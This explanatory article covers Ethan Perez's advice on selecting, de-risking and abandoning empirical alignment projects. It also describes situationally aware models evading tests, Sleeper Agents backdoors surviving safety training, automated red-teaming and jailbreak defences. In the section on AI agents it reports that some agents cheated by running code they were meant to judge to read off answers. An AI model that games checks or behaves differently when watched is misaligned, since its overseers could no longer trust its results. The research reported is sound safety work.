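# Ethan Perez's advice on choosing and dropping alignment research projects

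## Two ways of finding a project

Ethan Perez is a safety researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. He does empirical work in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. MATS, a training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, describes empirical research as hands-on work with real models (training, fine-tuning and measuring them) rather than reasoning from first principles alone. Empirical researchers can nearly always think of more experiments than they have time to run, so it matters a lot which ones they choose.

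On 10 April 2024 Perez published *How I select alignment research projects*, a lightly edited transcript of a video interview by Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni. Sleight was then one of Perez's research fellows and was looking for a fine-tuning recipe that would make models harder to attack. Balesni worked at Apollo Research on tests for scheming, which check whether a model can plan to do something bad later. Balesni was spending a month at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, partly to find out what Apollo should do next. Perez had written his doctoral thesis at New York University on fixing undesirable behaviour in language models, and had joined Anthropic in 2022, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*. His team there was working on adversarial robustness, which means keeping a model safe when someone deliberately writes inputs to break it.

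Much of the advice is for beginners, and Perez has mentored many of them. He took on fellows through MATS and the Astra Fellowship, which Constellation ran for about 20 people from January to April 2024. Anthropic has since started its own Fellows Program, which had its first cohort in March 2025, and listed Perez as a potential mentor for the May and July 2026 cohorts. These programmes last three to six months, so a fellow who spends the first two on the wrong project has little time for another.

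### Following a result

Perez describes two ways of finding a project. In top-down selection, or back-chaining, a researcher starts from a problem that matters and works back to an approach that would make progress on it. In bottom-up selection, or forward-chaining, the researcher starts from a technique or result that looks promising and works out along the way which problem it serves. Perez says that when he works bottom-up, he usually has a rough idea of how the work connects to some larger motivation but puts off spelling it out. He is drawn by low-hanging fruit, meaning useful results that are easy to get because nobody has tried yet.

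Balesni asked Perez when he thinks about a project's theory of change, the account of how it would end up making AI safer. Perez said he does this during the project. He argued that if a first look takes a couple of hours, or a few messages to a model, little is lost when the direction proves unimportant. That argument weakens as experiments get slower, and Perez later limits the advice accordingly.

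His first example concerns situational awareness. *Taken out of context* (2023) defines a situationally aware model as one that knows it is a model and can recognise whether it is in training, testing or deployment. This is a problem for safety research because such a model may know when developers are testing it and how the tests work. It could then pass the tests and behave differently afterwards, and the developers would see no sign that the tests had not worked.

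Perez knew in outline that people worried about this, but he had not ranked it as the area most in need of progress, and he spent less than half a day reading what others had written. He felt he had a way into the subject only after he thought of a question to put to a model, tried it, and found the response interesting. He tried it so early partly to have something to discuss. A colleague who is asked "are situational awareness tests an important direction?" can't say much, since the answer depends on which tests, but can react to a specific question and a model's replies to it. Perez usually writes up about a day's worth of such experiments with a provisional motivation, circulates the document, and uses the comments to help decide whether to go on.

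Research on the topic has since grown. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a dedicated benchmark and a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised alignment tests. This growth is only weak evidence for Perez's way of choosing projects, because other people had already identified the topic as important, and Perez calls his own effort a mini project and reports no finding from it.

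The second example dates from around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Few alignment researchers worked on language models then, and Perez remembers that much was unexplored. The usual way to teach a model what people want was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, typically by asking them which of two outputs is better. One such comparison carries very little information, far less than a written remark such as "the summary leaves out why the couple broke up". Perez spent a day or two checking whether a model could act on a remark like that in its prompt. It seemed to work, which gave him a reason to build a training method based on it.

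Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) began with the same question in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, on which Perez was senior author. They gave models sentences containing up to ten offensive words and told them to remove up to three specific ones. The largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. The rate was 8.7% for a model with about 6.7 billion parameters and about 1% for the two smallest models. The team dropped the smaller models because of these results.

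They then turned to summaries of Reddit posts:

- A model wrote a summary, and a person wrote feedback on it.
- The model produced 20 revised versions in light of the feedback.
- A similarity score picked the revision closest in meaning to the feedback.
- The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the revisions that came out on top.

With only 100 pieces of feedback, the resulting model wrote summaries that evaluators preferred to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time (±5 percentage points). When the model was fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries instead, the figure was 44%. The feedback itself contributed to the improvement, since the chosen revisions incorporated at least one point from it 72% of the time, compared with 15% for revisions the model made without seeing it.

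A year later, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, using 5,000 training samples and hired annotators, at a cost of $40,000 for data and human evaluation. The central idea held up, but choosing revisions by their similarity to the feedback now beat a random choice only 48.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. The team suspected this rule had worked before because they had written all the feedback themselves, whereas many annotators write in different ways. They instead asked a language model whether each revision incorporated the feedback. Combining the method with ordinary comparisons then produced summaries that evaluators preferred 50.8% of the time to human-written ones, which were themselves much better than the Reddit users' own.

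A day or two of trying things was enough to establish that models could use written feedback. It could not have shown which parts of a method would work on other people's data, and the first paper didn't show this either. Perez didn't need to think much about this project's importance, because RLHF already mattered to the field and a richer kind of feedback was an obvious extension.

### Choosing the topic and choosing the method

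Sleight wondered whether this approach works for Perez because he has good intuitions about alignment, and might not work for anyone else. Perez called the worry fair but denied having especially strong intuitions. He said he knows roughly which areas people consider relevant, has fewer opinions about them than most, and contributes by coming up with experiments. He thinks many areas of alignment have been discussed for years without anyone working out what experiment to run, and that a person who sees how to do that can skip much of the argument about whether the area matters. It helps to work somewhere like Anthropic, where colleagues' interests steer one towards reasonable problems.

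This means other people have already done much of the top-down thinking. Balesni noticed something similar when Perez described the robustness work. Perez's team had a clear reason to want models that resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), because he expected successful jailbreaks to start causing serious harm before long. They had no comparable reason to choose a particular method, and could train the language model itself to withstand attacks, run a monitor at test time, or use the model's internals. They tried things while thinking about the choice, and the results sometimes gave them clear reasons to switch approaches.

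Balesni said this sounded top-down in topic and bottom-up in method, and asked whether it was always that way. Perez gave the situational awareness questions as a counterexample, since he had chosen that topic opportunistically too. He could not say which mode took up more of his time. Balesni's description still fits most of what Perez recounts. It even partly fits the counterexample, because Perez had picked the topic casually but from a list that others had drawn up with some care.

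A direction that nobody has discussed is harder. Perez's example is activation steering, a technique that changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations as it runs. The first person to try it would have had more reason to ask what problem it solved. Even then, Perez thinks a loose argument might have been enough to justify a quick experiment before the serious conversations. The argument is that people care about RLHF, which guides a model's behaviour, and activation steering guides behaviour too.

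### When to explore and when to think first

Perez thinks the choice between the two modes depends largely on timing. Each clearly more capable generation of models, and each new kind of ability, makes possible research that nobody has done yet, so a researcher then gets further in a day by being opportunistic than by reasoning from first principles. He mentions GPT-4, models that handle images as well as text, and the tool that let models run code, and he urges his collaborators to play with whatever is new.

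Urgency is a reason to take the other approach. By 2024 AI companies had begun to publish responsible scaling policies, which commit them to having certain safeguards in place before they build more capable models. Some safety problems therefore had a deadline, and Perez thought researchers had to work on them in the order they would come up. He gives this as one of his reasons for working on robustness.

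Well-studied areas also need more thought beforehand. Perez would tell a collaborator working on adversarial attacks against image models to spend time reading the existing papers, because there are so many. His quick style suits fast, informative experiments, such as sending prompts to a model through OpenAI's public interface. He doubts that it carries over well to other kinds of work.

For other projects, an experiment can't settle the uncertainty. A model organism of misalignment is a model that researchers deliberately train to show a suspected failure so they can study it. Before building one, they have to decide which failure is worth showing, and they can't learn that from a training run. If the aim is to inform policy, Perez suggests asking people who know policymakers. If the aim is scientific, someone has to think it through. Evan Hubinger, who worked with Perez on such a project,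 spent a week considering which model organisms they should demonstrate, and Perez partly credits that week for leading them to *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). The paper found that standard safety training, including RLHF and adversarial training, can fail to remove a hidden goal or a backdoor (bad behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present).

It is probably the best-known work that Perez discusses in the interview, and it came from the approach he spends less time recommending. But Hubinger spent only a week on a narrow question within an existing project, so the example supports thinking hard about what to demonstrate but doesn't support spending months on general preparation.

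### Reading, and other people's projects

Perez has changed his mind twice about how much to read before choosing a project. Early on, he would spend a month reading and thinking first. Later he decided that much of the literature had little bearing on alignment and that his own problems were different enough for him to skip most of it. By 2024 he thought the right amount of reading depended on the topic, having found a lot of directly relevant research on adversarial robustness and some on backdoors. He advises reading quickly for perhaps a day before entering a new area and being critical about what applies. If nothing does, running one's own experiments will teach more, but any relevant work is worth following up because its results are already available.

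Balesni suggested that both Perez and the field had changed. The field now had research on AI control (methods meant to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned) and tests for many capabilities and tendencies, and anyone starting a project faced dozens of posts and papers. Perez agreed. If Balesni is right, the case for reading first has probably grown stronger since 2024, at least in areas where much has now been published.

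Perez gives similar advice about the fear of duplicating another group's work. He recommends talking to the group for about 30 minutes to learn what they are doing, then again asking critically whether they are really solving the same problem. In his experience, they almost always are not, or they approach it from a different angle. If they are solving the same problem and have already made progress, he would join them or work on something else. When both groups are just starting, he would collaborate if the skills fit and the people get on. If they can't work together, he thinks one group should take the project, even though deciding which may be awkward. He says he is often glad to be the one who leaves, because someone else is pursuing a good idea and he is free to work on another.

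That attitude is slightly at odds with the rest of the method. A researcher who pursues quick results on topics that everyone is discussing should expect others to do the same work, and one commenter on the interview argued that this approach leads to mediocre projects that somebody else would have done anyway. A half-hour conversation can reveal overlap only with groups the researcher already knows about, not with those who will have the same idea next month.

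### What beginners should take from it

Asked for a single takeaway, Perez said that the bottom-up approach is probably underrated in much of alignment research. He had seen many junior researchers spend a month reading about alignment, with the community's encouragement. Much of what they read criticises one direction or another, so they get discouraged and conclude that they need another month or three to decide what is worth doing. He would rather they did the fine-tuning run that takes an hour, then adjusted their direction based on the result and conversations with other people.

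Earlier in the same interview, Perez warned that a pure bottom-up approach will probably serve junior researchers less well, unless they have a mentor who can give them a good direction or tell them whether their own is well motivated. This warning is compatible with his other remark but easy to overlook. Perez's own mentees get this guidance through the programme. In his group of mentors at MATS, Anthropic researchers pitch projects at the start, fellows may pitch their own, and everyone then has about a week to try projects out before stating preferences. Fellows there can explore freely because an experienced person has usually vouched for the topic. Someone working alone would need to find people to ask.

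Earlier advice from the same programme puts importance first. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (Orpheus16 and danesherbs, 2023) lists the rules that Dane Sherburn drew from his time as a MATS scholar. The first is whether he can tell himself a believable story in which the project reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. Ideally, he would build a rough numerical model of how many "microdooms" the project averts, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of disaster. Readers liked the list but had trouble with this item. One asked whether any solo project had ever come out above one microdoom and suggested using nanodooms instead, and another asked for an example of a believable story.

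Such numbers are surely very rough before any work has begun, but the question is still worth asking early because it takes a few minutes and can rule out a project for which no story comes to mind. Most of Sherburn's other rules would fit in Perez's interview. They concern whether feedback will arrive within the first week or even the first day, whether an existing model could replace a slow fine-tuning run and make experiments 10 to 100 times quicker, and how easy the project would be to leave.

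## Testing an idea before committing to it

Trying an idea early saves time only if the first test is quick and its result is informative. Perez's advice on designing such tests is mostly in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, which he published in February 2024, two months before the interview. It relies on a principle that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt explained in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018): "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate". Steinhardt had made little progress for over a year before he started working this way. Afterwards he completed a project every four months on average, though he says other changes also helped.

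### Which step to do first

When a project has several steps that must all succeed, such as a proof that needs several intermediate results, Steinhardt orders them by how informative they are per unit of time, and he gives two ways to calculate this. He used to do the easy steps first, but then he would find an obstacle in the hard one that sank the whole plan, and most of the earlier work was wasted. Starting with the hardest step isn't quite right either, because people call a step hard both when it is likely to fail and when it takes a long time. A high risk of failure is a reason to do a step early, but a long duration is a reason to leave it until later, since an earlier failure might make it unnecessary.

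One way to order the steps assumes that a researcher learns whether a step has failed only on finishing it. If a step takes time *t* and has probability *p* of success, doing step 1 first takes t₁ + p₁t₂ on average, because step 2 only happens if step 1 succeeds. Doing step 2 first takes t₂ + p₂t₁. Step 1 should therefore go first when (1 − p₁)/t₁ is greater than (1 − p₂)/t₂, which means it has the higher chance of failure per day of work. Sorting steps by this ratio, highest first, also works for projects with many steps, because swapping two neighbouring steps doesn't change the expected time spent on the others, although Steinhardt thought such projects would require comparing every possible order.

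Two examples with made-up numbers illustrate the rule. Suppose step A takes 1 day and has a 50% chance of success, while step B takes 20 days and has a 90% chance. Doing A first takes 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 days on average, and doing B first takes 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 20.9 days. Now suppose A takes 10 days and B takes 1, with the same chances. Doing B first takes 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 days on average, and doing A first takes 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 10.5 days. The riskier step should now go second, although the wrong order adds only half a day.

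Steinhardt's other method assumes that a failure can appear at any moment during a step, at a constant rate λ. The chance of completing the step is then p = e^(−λt), which gives λ = ln(1/p)/t, and the researcher does the steps with the highest λ first. The two methods can give different orders, as when Steinhardt compares an easy task, with a 90% chance of success in 30 minutes, to a hard one with a 40% chance in 4 hours. If failures only appear at the end, doing the easy task first saves 24 minutes on average (a 10% chance of skipping 240 minutes) and doing the hard one first saves 18. If failures can appear at any time, λ is about 0.0035 per minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one, so the hard task should go first by a small margin. Steinhardt says both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong and that nobody can estimate the probabilities well. The rule is most useful when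 one step is clearly quick and risky, and he guesses that following it makes research two or three times as efficient.

He expects a larger gain from de-risking, which means running the easiest test that could show an idea will fail before committing to it. For example, before preparing a huge dataset, a researcher can download a few thousand entries and read some of them. Before building a difficult component, the researcher can substitute a version that is given the test answers. If the whole system performs badly even then, building the real component won't fix it.

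### From a chat message to a training run

With language models, the simplest test of an idea can be a single message typed on a phone. Perez estimates that starting with tests like this, rather than a large training run, can give at least ten times as much information in the same amount of time. *Tips* gives an order in which to try versions of an idea, and he advises skipping a step only for a very strong reason.

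To see how this works, imagine a researcher who wants a coding model's reports on its own work to mention any test it skipped.

1. The researcher begins with 10 to 100 chat messages to various models, improving the prompt after each kind of mistake. Here that means pasting in records of tasks where the model skipped a test, and asking for a report. If the reports already mention the skipped test, the problem may not exist in this form. If a clear instruction fixes them, training may be unnecessary.
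2. Next comes few-shot prompting, which means putting examples of good answers in the prompt. Perez starts with 1 to 10 handwritten examples, then finds labelled data and may fill all the space the model allows. If the reports improve, the researcher can rule out the explanation that the model is unable to spot a skipped test.
3. In best-of-N sampling, the model answers the same prompt N times and a scoring model picks the best answer. Perez considers 8 answers all right and 100 great. The researcher then reads the winners. If they confess to failures that never happened, the scoring is faulty, and reinforcement learning would have trained the model towards the same fault. If none of 100 reports mentions the skipped test, reinforcement learning will have little to build on.
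4. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the desired output. Perez checks that the model's error on examples kept out of training is lower than it would be from random guessing. The researcher in this example would also try unfamiliar kinds of task. If the reports improve only on familiar ones, the model has not learned to do this in general.
5. RLHF is the last resort, because the runs take longer, use more computing power and need more complicated code. By this point the researcher knows that the model can write such reports and that the scoring picks the right ones. What remains uncertain is whether training can make the behaviour reliable.

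Perez lists his work on language feedback among the projects he prototyped this way. Part of the language feedback method later failed when the feedback came from hired annotators, so a researcher who uses convenient data in the early steps should repeat the test on realistic data before paying for the later ones.

Failures on the lower steps are harder to interpret. Steinhardt warns that someone who says "I tried X and it didn't work" may have tried 0.1% of the possible ways to implement X. He asks why each attempt failed and looks for a reason that would rule out a whole family of approaches. One reader of *Tips* doubted that this is practical in deep learning, because abstract ideas there are very hard to falsify, and preferred to test many approaches quickly. For Perez's method, the two views lead to much the same behaviour early on, but if the first ten prompts failed, Steinhardt would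 look for a common cause before writing the eleventh.

### Slow loops and high fixed costs

Balesni asked Perez in the interview what would immediately put him off a project. Perez named an experiment loop of more than a day, measured from deciding on an experiment to having a result that guides the next one. A loop of more than a week is worse. He also mentioned a project requiring a month of work before it yields anything.

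These thresholds matter a lot in a three-month fellowship, which has about 65 working days. A fellow with a one-day loop can act on around 60 results, and one with a one-week loop can act on about a dozen. A month of preparation takes a third of the fellowship before the fellow gets a first result.

In *Tips*, Perez recommends that experiments someone runs often should take no longer than about 16 hours. The researcher can then start one in the evening, read the result in the morning, and spend the day writing the next. He thinks anything longer is almost never worth it, and suggests several ways to shorten a run:

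- use a smaller model, or fewer passes through the training data
- shorten the prompts and the model's answers
- test on 1,000 examples, or even 300, instead of a full dataset
- try best-of-N sampling before reinforcement learning.

Smaller tests are less precise. A success rate of 50% measured on 300 independent examples has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, compared with about 3 points on 1,000. Testing on 300 examples is enough to see whether an idea works at all, but not to choose between two methods that perform almost equally well.

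When an idea needs a lot of upfront work, Perez's default is to look for a simpler experiment that gives a similar signal. He allows exceptions for ideas so good that somebody ought to do the work anyway. His example is RLHF, which he guesses took capable people on OpenAI's alignment team many months. The exception is reasonable, but such ideas are easier to recognise afterwards, and Perez offers no way to tell them in advance from ordinary ideas that need as much upfront work.

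The up-front work of testing an idea also changes as tools improve. Perez said OpenAI's fine-tuning service had made things much easier for his outside collaborators, because they could fine-tune a model with a single function call and get sensible default settings. When Balesni asked what tools were still missing, Perez said he wanted an efficient RLHF implementation that people knew to be correct. Steinhardt points out that building tools early is hard because researchers often don't know what they need until they have more experience.

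### Whether success would matter

An idea can pass all of these tests and still not be worth pursuing. To check, Perez writes a two-page document that covers the problem and why it matters, a possible solution, and the experiments he would run. He sends it to people whose views on AI safety he respects and people who know how hard the experiments would be. Often the most relevant comment at this stage is that the project wouldn't be very important even if it were extremely successful. He has found researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, particularly good at giving this kind of feedback.

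The comment is useful because no result from the project could have revealed the problem, and each successful experiment would have encouraged the researcher to continue. Getting the comment also takes little time, so by Steinhardt's rule it should come early. A document that takes a day to write, and has perhaps a one in three chance of showing that a three-month project is pointless, is a much better first step than most experiments.

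*Tips* deliberately leaves out project selection, which Perez calls important but "orthogonal" to how one does the research. The post's emphasis on speed therefore isn't meant as a way to decide what is worth studying, and neither are the rough weights he gives to what he looks for in collaborators. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70% (45% for implementation speed and 25% for the ability to make things work). Driving the project's direction counts for 20%, split evenly between day-to-day decisions and the larger question of what to pursue. Clear communication gets 5%, and other qualities, such as being a good teammate, get the last 5%.

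These weights describe people who join projects Perez supervises, in highly experimental work on language models. He puts more weight on execution for junior collaborators because he often sets the direction himself, so the numbers don't show that he thinks direction matters less than speed. Someone without such a supervisor also has to choose a direction, which makes the 70% a poor guide to how that person should divide their time. Perez also thinks most people can get good at these skills with 6 to 18 months of practice, and says he was still bad at implementing things quickly six months after he started doing research.

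### Experiments run by AI agents

Perez gave this advice when people wrote most of their own experiment code. By late 2026, AI agents could do much of that work and, in some settings, could also choose the experiments.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), a study from its Fellows Program, tested this on weak-to-strong supervision, an alignment problem in which a weak model trains a stronger one. This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model only matches its teacher and 1 if it reaches its best possible performance. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, they reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

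That score came from the task the agents had been optimising, so the tests on other tasks are more informative. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also cheated. One found it could run the code it was supposed to judge and read off the answers, and Anthropic disqualified entries like this.

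The agents made less progress when Anthropic prescribed a sequence of planning and coding steps. Without prescribed steps, they designed experiments that needed few resources before committing to more demanding ones, much as *Tips* recommends. They also did better when each began from a different vague suggestion, because otherwise they all soon settled on similar ideas. But Anthropic had deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective score, and acknowledges that most alignment problems are less tidy.

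In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported on agents doing everyday research work at the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models and delivers their answers.

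OpenAI had also found that experiments per researcher reached a record in August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the company's computing power had grown substantially too, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from agents. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents.

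*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the choice of experiments from the coding. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a second model, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each of the eight AI research tasks had a limit of 40 hours on one H100, a chip used for training AI. At least two human experts attempted every task under the same conditions, and the best attempt served as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a comparable score in less than half the computing time (2.3 times as efficient, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost.

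This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have quick feedback and easily checked results, the conditions in which Perez says his own approach works best. They also gave the models the problem to solve, so the result provides little evidence about choosing a problem.

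The evidence on choosing problems is weaker. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. However, the researchers had first talked through their disagreements, and a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* confirmed that their agreement before then was no better than chance. If one reader of the two-page document thinks the project doesn't matter, that opinion may therefore be mostly noise, so it is worth asking several people and getting them to discuss their reasons.

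*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' proposals with what researchers in the same fields later published. The models matched the fields' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. The comparison measures how closely the proposals resemble later work, not how good they are.

None of these studies tested Perez's thresholds, so any revision of them is an inference. The threshold of one month's work before a first experiment probably needs the most revision, since an agent that writes the code in a day or two removes much of the reason to avoid the project. The 25% success rate on model-serving code suggests this may not yet hold for projects that need complex infrastructure. The 16-hour limit is built around a person's working day, and matters less when an agent can read a result overnight and start the next run. Short feedback loops should still help,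 because agents also learn from each result before choosing the next experiment. Asking people to read two pages first is probably more useful than it was in 2024, because agents can now carry an unimportant project much further before anyone questions it.

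## Deciding when to switch projects

Even an important project that passes its early tests can stall. Perez describes a common trap in which a project makes some progress, but too slowly, and never clearly shows that the approach works. There are always more variations that might help, so the researcher can lose months trying them. An outright failure would waste less time, because the researcher would know to stop.

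Perez thinks people deciding whether to continue a project should compare it with the best other project they could be doing. They tend to ask instead whether continuing would be useful, and he points out that it nearly always would, since more work usually produces something. Suppose a fellow has two months left and gives the current project a 30% chance of a good result in that time. Continuing is better than doing nothing, but it is a mistake if another project of similar importance has a 50% chance.

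This only works for someone who knows the alternatives, so Perez tries to keep them clearly in mind while he works. He finds that this also makes it emotionally easier to leave a project, because he can switch to a direction that excites him more without first having to conclude that the old one has failed. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, he adds that people easily come to believe their current direction is the only one, but usually find plenty of others once they talk to colleagues.

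### Letting a model write the questions

Perez's main example of switching began with a side project to test whether language models would say that they sought power, or express other attitudes that worry alignment researchers. Each evaluation needed many examples. He wrote some by hand and sent them to Surge, a company that pays people to produce data, and its workers wrote more. Each round took about a week, and the task was harder than he had expected, so it required a lot of back and forth with the workers. He spent 20% of his time on this and the rest on another project, which already had some results.

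Perez became convinced that a language model should be able to write the evaluations. On a Friday, he told his collaborators that he would get models to produce them over the weekend. He started sampling from models the next day, and by the end of the weekend he had, he says, hundreds of working evaluations. He says that after that he no longer considered continuing the other project. The evaluations led to the paper *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022).

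The evaluations were the slow project. Perez changed how he produced the examples, and the choice between the two projects became obvious only after that. Someone who took the warning about slow progress literally might instead have dropped the evaluations and kept the main project.

Something similar had happened earlier, when Perez was an intern at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with the researcher Geoffrey Irving. They wanted a set of hard questions with no known answers to test scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on problems that people can't easily check. One proposed technique is debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges.

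Perez looked through published collections of Google searches, but most of the searches were for simple facts. He tried filtering very large datasets and considered going through the text used to train language models. When he told a colleague about this, she asked whether he had tried generating the questions with a language model, and sent him some right after the meeting. He thought they were excellent, and the project changed direction that week.

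Once the team could generate questions easily, they also began to look for questions that make a chatbot misbehave. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write half a million questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier judged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) offensive, and no one had written any of the questions by hand. Finding a prompt that produced suitable questions usually took a few minutes.

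When the team trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, their rate rose above 40%. But 78% of the model's questions contained the word "invisible", so most of them exploited the same weakness. The team recommended using the method alongside human testing, partly because a flawed classifier can miss failures.

Balesni suggested that a researcher may need to struggle with a problem before seeing how a new capability could help. Perez thought he could have reached both solutions sooner. When he now sees people doing a task by hand, his instinct is to ask them to try it with a language model. At DeepMind, the idea came from someone who wasn't working on the problem, which is a good reason to tell other people about a difficulty before spending another month on it.

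### What became of the robustness work

A team can also keep its topic and change its method. In April 2024, Perez's team was still deciding whether to defend against jailbreaks with training, a monitor or the model's internals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presented a monitor, and Perez was one of the paper's two advising authors. Separate classifiers check what the user writes and what the model replies, and block harmful material. The team trained these classifiers on examples a language model generated from written rules about what to allow.

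The main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a domain. Nobody found one for the prototype in an estimated 3,000-plus hours of trying, despite a reward of up to $15,000. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

The team kept the approach and worked on these problems. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the updated version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power than an unguarded model. In a week-long public test that February, 339 people attacked a guarded model, and one found a universal jailbreak.

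*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. The team first replaced the check on the user's message with a classifier that also reads the model's reply in context. This more than halved the number of serious vulnerabilities per attempt but took 50% more compute to run than the earlier system. They then reduced the compute in stages and began using the model's internals, another of the options from 2024. In the final system, a probe that needs little compute reads the activations Claude already produces while answering. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a larger classifier.

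Anthropic reports about 1% more computation and refusals on 0.05% of harmless queries. More than 1,700 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak against the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme had found some against an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Perez is again among the authors. This work took almost two years from the time of the interview, and at two points the team had a defence that clearly worked but cost too much. Treating either point as the slow-progress trap would have been a mistake, because that trap concerns projects that never show that their approach works. The team had shown that its approach worked and knew what to fix.

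### Why beginners should hold one project

Perez was running two projects when he switched to model-written evaluations, and Balesni asked whether he would recommend working on two at once. Perez mostly wouldn't recommend it for junior researchers. He thinks it is very hard to do even one project well, and that each has a fixed overhead, which is larger for people who know less about the field. They have to attend the meetings, read the papers and keep track of the code before they can contribute much.

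Perez roughly estimated that someone new to research produces a net output close to zero at 20 hours a week on a project, and about 10 useful hours at 30. If overhead stays at 20 hours a week per project, 60 hours on one project gives 40 useful hours, while splitting them evenly between two gives 10 on each, or 20 in total. In a 40-hour week, one project gives 20 useful hours, and an even split between two gives none.

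These are impressions from a conversation, not measurements. Perez thinks the benefit of concentrating is, if anything, larger, because someone who works on a single project for 60 hours a week remembers the whole code base and can build on earlier experiments. He isn't telling beginners to work that much. In *Tips*, he warns about burnout and says that he and others often increased their hours gradually, over months or years.

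The same reasoning explains why a side project could work for Perez. Suppose an experienced researcher has a fixed overhead of only 5 hours a week per project. A 60-hour week then leaves 55 useful hours with one project and 50 with two, so the researcher loses only 5 hours by keeping an alternative ready. By Perez's figures, a beginner who spent 20% of that week, or 12 hours, on a side project would get nothing from it. His best example of switching therefore relied on an arrangement he advises beginners against.

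Beginners can explore alternatives with less work. Perez suggests asking people which other directions seem promising, which takes no experiments. If one stands out, the beginner can write a two-page proposal, like those Perez writes for his own ideas, and see whether it interests anyone. If it does, the next step is to explicitly pause the current project and spend a week de-risking the alternative. A new model can also justify a pause, for example if it makes experiments on debate much easier to run. After the week, the beginner decides which project to continue.

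A week is about 8% of a three-month fellowship, so a fellow has time for one such test but probably not several. The test also needs to happen early, because writing the paper takes time too. *Tips* allows two to four weeks or more for this, including time to run the missing experiments that people notice only when they write. A fellow who switches halfway through a 13-week programme would therefore have roughly two and a half to four and a half weeks to get the new project's main results.

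### Leaving a swamp or working through it

The reader of *Tips* who preferred to test many approaches quickly also saw this as the way to get a stuck project moving, and recommended Michael Bernstein's Stanford lecture slides, *Velocity in Research*. Bernstein calls a long period of being stuck "the swamp", such as when a model performs badly or engineering problems keep appearing.

Perez agreed that speed helps but thought language model research was a special case. Capabilities are advancing so quickly, he said, that the field has many more easy results left to find than almost any other. A researcher who is bogged down has therefore probably used up the easy results on that problem and should usually look for easier ones elsewhere, unless someone really needs to solve that particular problem.

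Bernstein takes nearly the opposite view of leaving a project. He says that almost every project has a swamp and that people typically give up after a week in one, which he calls the "fatal flaw fallacy". Their next project will have a swamp too, so he wants them to get better at escaping. Each week, the researcher picks the riskiest question and does only the work needed to answer it, faking or simplifying everything else.

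In one of Bernstein's examples, a team wanted to know whether an algorithm could learn quickly enough how best to organise a group of people. The team simulated groups using roughly accurate numbers, rather than building software for real ones, and found that the idea might work. If a team makes many different attempts in a week and they all fail, Bernstein is still pleased, because the team has probably learned a lot.

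Bernstein does drop projects. His slides include an idea for social media feeds that would use extra information about what a person was posting. The team paid designers to sketch it, decided it wasn't good enough and dropped it. The team had answered its question by then, so this is a different reason for dropping a project.

Perez's cases fit Bernstein's advice at least as well as they fit his reply to the reader. When the evaluations were going slowly, he tried a new method over a weekend, and progress sped up. At DeepMind, he and his colleagues first found a new way to get the questions they needed, and later changed what the questions were for. He abandoned a different project, which he doesn't describe as stuck.

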